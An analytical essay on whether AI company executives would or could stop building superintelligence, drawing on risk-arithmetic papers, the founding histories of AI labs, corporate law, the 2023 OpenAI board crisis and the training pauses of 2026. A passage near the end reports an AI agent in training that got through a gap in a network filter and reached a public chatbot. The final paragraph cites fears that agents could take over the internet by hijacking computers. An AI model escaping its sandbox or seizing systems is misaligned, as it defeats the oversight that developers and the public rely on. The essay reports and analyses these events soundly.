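Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that selfish people who expect AI to arrive anyway should still pay a lot to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head. On Jones's central assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. That figure depends heavily on the inputs, and the best amount was zero in a third of his simulations, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

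Most of the benefit of stopping would go to other people. A company that lowered the risk by one percentage point would give each of roughly 340 million Americans a benefit worth $100,000, or $34 trillion in total, but its chief executive would get only one person's share. Even a self-interested executive who valued their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure, should give up no more than $100 million for that percentage point, and stopping a frontier company could easily cost its founder more than that.

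A selfish executive could therefore refuse to stop alone and still sincerely want a law that stops everyone. Governments are better placed to count the full $34 trillion. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

### The prospect of living for centuries

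*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), takes the argument about longer life much further. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. His reason is that everyone now alive is going to die anyway, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing.

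Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because the chance of survival times 1,400 would be more than 40. Where the worked example used 1.2, Bostrom's figures give 35 (1,400 divided by 40).

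That result depends heavily on how much a person cares about the distant future. If the gain were 20 extra years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%. If people discount future years by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit for the full 1,400 years drops from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would probably refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this with a mild preference for earlier years over later ones, which on its own would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%.

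Most of the paper is about how long to wait, because the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but 2.5% of people die each year if the average person has 40 years left. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula, without discounting, is zero for a starting risk of 10%, eight months for 20%, and about nine years for 50%.

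But 2.5% is an average that includes the old and the sick. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08% chance of dying in a given year. For that person, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. The heads of AI companies are older, but most still have an annual risk far below 2.5%. Bostrom says that the young and healthy can wait longer. His argument gives an 80-year-old a strong selfish reason to want superintelligence soon, but it gives most of the people building it a much weaker one.

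Like Kokotajlo, Bostrom thinks delay helps most once researchers have the finished system to study, and many of his scenarios favour a pause of months or a few years at that point, before full deployment. An executive who accepts this will probably reject a request to stop today but could agree now to pause later. Bostrom makes no policy recommendation, and warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause when it would help.

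Both papers mostly assume that somebody can make the decision for the whole world. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary on Jones, calls this "a big if!" An executive with rivals can't choose a launch date for everyone, and can accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still face the choice in the table above.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected online that superintelligence is not the only route to a longer life, and that Bostrom models the alternatives only as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In his paper's example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A selfish person who wants to live for centuries therefore has good reason to put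 money into ageing research first.

Another reader objected that death is not the worst outcome. If AI obeys a few powerful people, everyone else could end up in servitude with no means of escape. Such an outcome has a value below zero in the worked example, which makes building AI look worse. But this prospect may not deter the head of an AI company, who may expect to be one of the powerful.

### Future people and people who never agreed

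Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. This angered the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that he objected particularly because Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. A forum reader compared the approach to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethical theory and was working out what follows from one part of a more plausible theory. He added that governments already give little weight to people in the distant future.

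Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. When Jones put more weight on the future, the acceptable risk fell towards zero if AI had no effect on the death rate, but rose above 90% if AI halved it, because future people would live longer too. That second result seems hard to take seriously, and it depends on AI being the only way to get those extra years.

Calling Bostrom's calculation immoral doesn't show that it wrongly predicts what selfish people will do. A stronger objection is that many people don't have the preferences it assumes. Readers pointed out that many people want their children to outlive them, want humanity to continue, or have no wish to live for a thousand years. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life that long. He has no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing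 that people would accept a risk anywhere near 97%.

Caring about humanity's survival has a surprisingly large effect in the worked example. Suppose the person also values humanity's continued existence, whatever kind of future it gets, and would lose that value along with their own life. If it is worth more than 1.2 to them, slightly more than their own ordinary life, then stopping alone is the better choice even if it cuts the risk by only one point, compared with the two points a purely selfish person needed. A fairly modest amount of conscience therefore does more to justify stopping alone than self-preservation does, though advocates chose self-preservation because it seemed to require no conscience.

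A separate problem is that other people bear the risk without having a say in the decision. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in the back whether to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

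It is hard to say what asking for consent would involve. In medicine, informed consent means that any patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right, nobody could build anything that affected the whole world. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his later reply to Bostrom, he suggested consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

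Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for continued AI development because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. An executive who asks only whether the next model is worth the risk could reach that point without making a decision that looked reckless.

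### What people want besides survival

The 0.03 in the worked example stands for whatever a person gains by taking part, and for someone already rich, most of that gain probably isn't money. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to speed up AI. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commerce does. He bases this partly on the end of an essay in which Amodei writes of humanity finding the strength to prevail in the darkest circumstances, but such a passage is weak evidence of a person's motives.

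If taking part is worth 0.1 instead of 0.03, stopping alone has to cut the risk by almost seven percentage points to be worthwhile. Building is then worth 1.04, so the person no longer wants even a general stop. Someone who longs to be remembered for creating superintelligence could quite easily value taking part that highly. They still have some reason to be careful, because nobody will remember them if everyone dies. Advocates could also try to offer them credit for stopping, but that credit is worth much less if rivals continue and everything turns out fine.

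Some people may simply want to see what happens. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that even if AI was not going to be good for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes this remark.

Fear of a rival's control is probably a stronger motive than curiosity, and it can motivate people with no interest in glory. Suppose a person thinks that life under a rival's superintelligence would be no better than ordinary life, and that only staying in the race can prevent the rival from taking control. Stopping alone would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction from 20% to below 1.6%. Häggström observes that such distrust helped start several of the leading companies. Telling this person that superintelligence is dangerous may make matters worse, because a more powerful technology is more frightening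 in a rival's hands. They might still agree to a stop that also bound the rival.

A few people do not think human extinction would be a disaster. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly argued with Musk about this and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone, given that humans replaced earlier species. Yudkowsky and Soares, who report both remarks, think such views are much rarer than indifference to the danger.

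Valuing successor minds can affect the decision even for a person less committed to them than Page or Sutton. In the worked example, death was worth nothing. If the person values a world of successor minds even a tenth as much as their own ordinary life, building becomes slightly better than a general stop, at 1.004 against 1. To persuade this person to stop, an advocate would have to argue that those minds would have nothing in them worth valuing, because proving that AI will replace humanity would not be enough.

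## How warnings about AI helped to create AI companies

Distrust of rivals helped start several of the companies that advocates now want to stop, and the advocates themselves probably helped too. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) questioned whether anyone had done more to speed up AI than the people who warn against it. He argued that two decades of advocacy had persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and that some of them had then set out to build it.

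Anyone who warns that superintelligence is dangerous also tells the listener that it is powerful and may be near. A listener who believes both claims may decide to stop building it, or never to start. But a listener can also pursue the power and ignore the danger, or conclude from both claims that someone trustworthy should build it first.

### DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, and his institute only later turned to making it "friendly", as Keach Hagey recounts in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Yudkowsky influenced the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders, and helped to connect the company with Thiel. Landau-Taylor adds that Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's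 first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, also invested early.

At least one of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, took the danger seriously. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that Legg had been an early member of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and had given talks warning about the risk. Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in 2018, soon after Legg had founded two teams there. One worked on safety, and the other, more secretive, worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Some of Ngo's friends nicknamed the AGI team the "danger team". Legg evidently founded both teams in response to the warning.

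Thiel apparently stopped donating to work on AI safety after 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he said in a September 2025 lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

DeepMind's history is weak evidence about whether asking people to stop works, because Yudkowsky's institute was not asking for that at the time and hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. It is better evidence of what can happen when people who are both excited and worried about AI introduce a start-up to a rich investor.

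### OpenAI

OpenAI is a better test, because its founders considered stopping AI and left a written record of why they didn't try. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn partly from Musk's lawsuit against the company.

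Both men had heard the warnings by then. Altman had taken two sentences to settle whether to build AI, but the warnings did influence how they meant to build it. Altman wrote in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to his quarrel with Google's Larry Page over whether human extinction would matter, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk said Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "There was no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He had an obvious interest in telling this story because he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and the lawyers disputed how much AI safety had mattered to him, according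 to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. The verdict doesn't settle the dispute, because the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The emails from the time are better evidence, and they support what he says about Google. In February 2016 Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He proposed paying whatever it took to hire the best researchers.

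In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to give AI technology away would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that the company could become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, if only for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Yudkowsky and Soares also recall advising both Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. This evidence makes it hard to blame the outcome on advocates failing to tell the founders not to go ahead.

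OpenAI's founders feared that one person would control AI, and some of them soon had this fear about Musk, a fellow founder. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him that the structure under negotiation could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They said Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Musk left in 2018, and OpenAI has since claimed that he did so because he didn't get majority equity and full control.

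In early 2023 Altman tweeted that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to speed up AGI, and suggested he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which describes the tweet, notes that one could read it as trolling. By then Yudkowsky was OpenAI's best-known critic and had said he cried alone at night after its creation. So the tweet alone is weak evidence of how much he influenced the company.

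### Anthropic and xAI

The people who left OpenAI over safety started another competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, citing ideas about alignment, according to Landau-Taylor. Ngo finds this ironic, because Dario Amodei had done much to put OpenAI ahead. He had pushed to enlarge its GPT language models, partly arguing that safety researchers needed stronger models to study, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo thinks that racing for OpenAI helped create the problem Amodei now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic. Ngo credits Anthropic, however, with holding back its Claude model before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both accounts come from critics, and Anthropic's founders would presumably put more weight on what they thought OpenAI was getting wrong.

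Musk repeated this pattern in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and also founded xAI to build them. He said he founded it because AI was coming whether or not he took part, and he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. At the trial he argued that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by denying it to anyone seeking profit. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

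Altman in 2015 and Musk in 2023 gave essentially the same reason for building AI, which was that somebody would build it anyway. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, notes that he calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope". A person decides that an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and then becomes one of the main people bringing it about. If this describes Altman and Musk, the most useful thing an advocate could have told them was that stopping AI was possible. More evidence of danger would only have made it seem more urgent to build AI before Google did.

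### One builder is enough

A warning can backfire even if nearly everyone responds to it sensibly. Suppose advocates reach 50 people with the money and talent to start a serious AI company, and each has an independent 2% chance of responding by starting one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Persuading the other listeners offsets this only if some of them would otherwise have built AI and nobody takes their place, but most people who hear a warning about superintelligence had no plans to build it.

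The 2% won't stay fixed either, because once one listener has started a company, the others have a new rival to fear, as Google was for OpenAI's founders and OpenAI was for Anthropic's.

Landau-Taylor recalls raising this danger in 2013 with two leaders of the movement, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute. Both knew the argument and agreed that their campaign might inspire people to speed up AI research, but neither gave any reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. This account relies on his memory alone, and he was criticising the people he spoke to. He also admits that he and others wrongly expected something like the Space Race, with safety researchers competing against credible foreign projects. Instead, American companies competed with each other for profit.

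He expects the same thing to happen with governments. He argues that if advocates convince Washington that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, Washington will fund AI research for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thinks this has begun. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus describes how Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that years of talk about world-changing AI had made Hegseth more eager to have it.

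AI has become far more capable than Marcus expected, which undermines his complaint that the warnings oversold the technology. That progress also weakens his explanation of Hegseth's behaviour, because a defence secretary in 2026 could see what the models did without reading Yudkowsky.

### The valley between ignorance and alarm

Gideon Futerman, who writes about AI governance, made a subtler version of the argument in 2025. He proposed that safety first falls and then rises as US officials come to appreciate what AGI could do. While they see little potential in it, ordinary worries about jobs, deepfakes and children can still produce rules that slow AI down. When they understand it moderately well, they see an enormous strategic advantage and want to get it before China does. Futerman called this middle stage a "valley of doom". Officials see the AI itself as the threat only when they fully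 understand what it could do.

On this view, raising awareness is worthwhile only if it goes far enough. An advocate who only partly persuades an official may do more harm than one who does nothing. Futerman offered no measurements, and nobody knows how wide the valley is. But the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is a good precedent for his argument. It failed even though governments acknowledged how dangerous nuclear weapons were, because they were also thinking about their own security. In September 2026, Scott Bessent reasoned like an official in the middle of the valley when he ruled out a pause because China would not pause.

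OpenAI's founders also fit this pattern, except that the rival they feared was Google rather than China. Musk's case suggests that how much a person fears AI matters less than whom they fear. He has said for years that AI could kill everyone, but his emails from 2016 are about Google's DeepMind winning.

Alarming people who haven't yet entered the AI race, such as officials, investors and potential founders, is more dangerous than alarming the heads of frontier companies. Those heads already believe that powerful AI is near, so another private conversation can teach them little that would make them race harder, though it could make them more afraid of one another.

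### Advocates who became builders

Landau-Taylor mostly criticizes people who heard the warnings, whereas Ngo criticizes people who gave them. Ngo uses "pessimization" for the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal. He argues that researchers who joined AI companies to make AI safe ended up doing some of the most important work in making it capable.

Ngo's clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others worked on it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. The technique also made the models much better products. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from example answers. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT,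 gave a model access to the web, partly in the hope of making it more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Ngo gives similar weight to Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind. Ngo says DeepMind had paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models because its senior scientists expected AGI to come from other methods. When Irving arrived, he argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the project that added human feedback.

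Ngo thinks the researchers' reasons for all this were too convenient. One was that holding back AI now would create an "overhang" of unused chips or ideas, which would make later progress more sudden, so it was safer to go faster today. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down. Altman made the argument too, and Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the surplus Altman had said he was worried about. Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once downvoted a post critical of the industry because he was afraid of alienating the company.

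Christiano disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversation. The comparison between the small and large models is evidence against this, though it measured which people preferred, not how many would have used a slightly worse chatbot.

A more general reply is that making AI capable was always much easier than making it safe, so almost any group that worked on both would have made more progress on capability. If that is right, Ngo needs to show that these researchers had a better option, and it isn't obvious what it was. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He concludes only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

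### What would have happened without the warnings

Without the warnings, the companies might not have existed, but the technology might still have arrived at about the same time. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

According to Barchart's *We Got Very Close to Not Starting OpenAI*, Altman later said that the founders almost didn't start the company because AGI sounded crazy and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. A small influence can tip a decision that close, and without people who had argued for years that AGI was possible and would matter more than anything else, Altman might well have stuck to ordinary start-ups.

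OpenAI's early pay is further evidence of this. In a February 2016 email, Brockman listed competing offers, including a verbal one from Facebook's AI laboratory of about $1.25 million a year to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. OpenAI was paying its founding team a salary of $275,000 and a small share of Y Combinator's stock. Researchers might accept less money for many reasons, including the chance to work with other good researchers. But Musk and Altman recruited on the promise of AI that would benefit everyone, and that promise mattered more to people who thought AI in the wrong hands could be a disaster. On the eve of the launch, Altman passed on the team's remark that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

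The same email is good evidence that the technology would have been developed anyway. Google and Facebook were already paying some individual researchers more than $750,000 a year, and Apple was offering $550,000 in cash. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Companies were spending this money for commercial reasons and would have funded AI research somewhere.

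People who never accepted the warnings also got close to the frontier. By one index of AI ability, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. Yann LeCun, who co-founded Facebook's AI laboratory, was still unconvinced by the arguments about risk that year. China's DeepSeek followed in January 2025. But both companies got there after OpenAI had shown that very large language models worked, and following that discovery was much easier than betting on it first. If Ngo is right that DeepMind was neglecting language models until Irving arrived, Google might have taken some years longer without OpenAI, though nobody has made a good estimate of how many.

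Defenders of these companies reply that the warnings also produced leaders who worry about AI's risks. Without Anthropic, they say, its place would have gone to a company that did less work on alignment and would never have called for a way to coordinate a global pause, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a partial defence by the researcher Jacob Hilton, argues that OpenAI's leaders disagree with their critics largely about facts. They expect AI to improve more gradually, are more optimistic about solving alignment by experiment, and are more concerned about bad actors. If they are right, founding OpenAI may have been a reasonable response to the warnings.

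But a worried leader is less able to act on that worry when there are several competitors. In 2015 Google was so far ahead that persuading it alone might have been enough to slow the field, although Page would have been hard to persuade. OpenAI's founders set out to end that lead and succeeded, so advocates now have to persuade several companies.

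## What a persuaded chief executive can stop

If advocates persuade the head of one of these companies that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, that person could order the thousands of people needed to build it to leave the chips idle. But other people could reverse the order, replace the person who gave it, or continue the work elsewhere.

### Owned and borrowed power

A few people in the industry hold enough voting shares to control their companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. If Zuckerberg stopped Meta from training large models, its other shareholders could sue him or sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote him.

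A board appoints most chief executives and can dismiss them, and they keep the job while directors, staff, suppliers and backers support what they are doing. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Alphabet owns it. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. Executives like these have great freedom to pursue aims that the people around them share, but much less to abandon them.

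Executives presumably know this, which may discourage them from trying. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo told a New York Times reporter that some people in the industry "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel unable to stop on their own. This is a second-hand report about unnamed people, but someone whose power depends on others might well feel that way.

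### What the law allows

Company law gives directors considerable freedom to halt a project. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on good information and for the company's benefit, and they rarely second-guess a business decision unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption. The directors of an ordinary corporation could therefore cancel a dangerous model and cite as reasons the lawsuits and lost customers an accident would bring.

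Directors would be in a weaker legal position if they said they were stopping purely for humanity's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect the company from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation can't defend a public mission that openly gives up on making money for shareholders. Directors also need a shareholder vote to dissolve the company or sell nearly all of its assets, so a long delay is legally easier than closing down.

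OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to stop developing AI. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They may stop for humanity's sake and openly give that as their reason. But nobody outside the company can use this law to make them stop, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors struck the balance.

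Shareholders normally elect the directors, and both companies have tried to loosen that control. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would elect a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees can't cancel a training run, but they can choose directors who would support an executive who did. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

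OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more direct authority. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. A safety committee of the foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions. However, the two boards had almost the same members when the arrangement began.

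An earlier OpenAI board had even clearer authority on paper, and lost a fight with its own chief executive in five days.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

At the time, the non-profit's six directors governed OpenAI and had no duty to make a profit for its investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six board members dismissed Altman on a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers, including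 Jakub Pachocki, then resigned too. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many employees stood to lose a large payout. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not removed Altman over malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

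Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear had written two months earlier that if AI development was at a speed of ten, it should slow to a one or a two. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

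By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only one of the four to keep his seat.

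Microsoft had no vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could offer the staff a place to continue the same work. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, but a collapse that weekend would mostly have moved the work to Microsoft.

This was not an attempt to stop AI, though people sometimes remember it as one. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things, so safety was part of the dispute over his candour. But the directors never told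 the staff that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe, and we can't know how the staff would have responded if they had.

The case also differs from the one advocates hope for, because the staff were loyal to the person who wanted to continue. A popular chief executive who decided to stop would start in a stronger position than the board did. It's unclear how long that advantage would last, since the staff may have been loyal to Altman partly because of what he was building.

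Shear's case is closer to what advocates hope for. He had publicly called for slowing AI by 80 or 90%, and he was OpenAI's chief executive for about two days with the board's full support. He spent that time dealing with the revolt and did not slow any AI development.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

Three years later, Altman stopped a good deal of work at OpenAI and kept his job. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company said on August 7, 2026, that it was pausing internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until it had stricter security. Tests had suggested that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

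OpenAI revealed on August 18 that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. Its new monitoring system increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%. But OpenAI began training a more powerful model ten days after the announcement.

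The September pause was shorter but covered more. On September 20 an AI agent in training, which was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and decided never to resume training the model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

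OpenAI explained that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. This probably made the pause easier to order, because when the written assumption turned out to be false, nobody first had to convince others that AI might cause extinction. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

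Staff can also prompt a stop. OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Altman and Brockman later said they had accepted the competitive disadvantage of the training pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They didn't quantify the disadvantage.

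### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic announced three restraints on November 30, 2026. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

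The company will also wait 14 days after training each more capable model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It calls this wait an experiment and exempts safety and security work. It is also holding back models from general release until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a pause on new advanced models in general, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers only some of them.

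Outsiders can't easily check the delay. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was going to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause.

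The company's share prospectus provides better evidence. In it, Anthropic had told investors on October 26 that it had chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but believes that something really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

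Anthropic had also been speeding up before the delay. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic released new models on November 9, and its share price rose on the day it announced the delay.

Each of these restraints has a condition for resuming work, and the company that imposed the restraint decides when the condition has been met. None of them required staff or backers to give up the aim of building more powerful AI. Within those limits, executives whose power depends on the support of others have stopped work for days or weeks, much more easily than the 2023 crisis suggested they could.

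### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents more capable than those in the incident, but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet by hijacking the computers connected to it.

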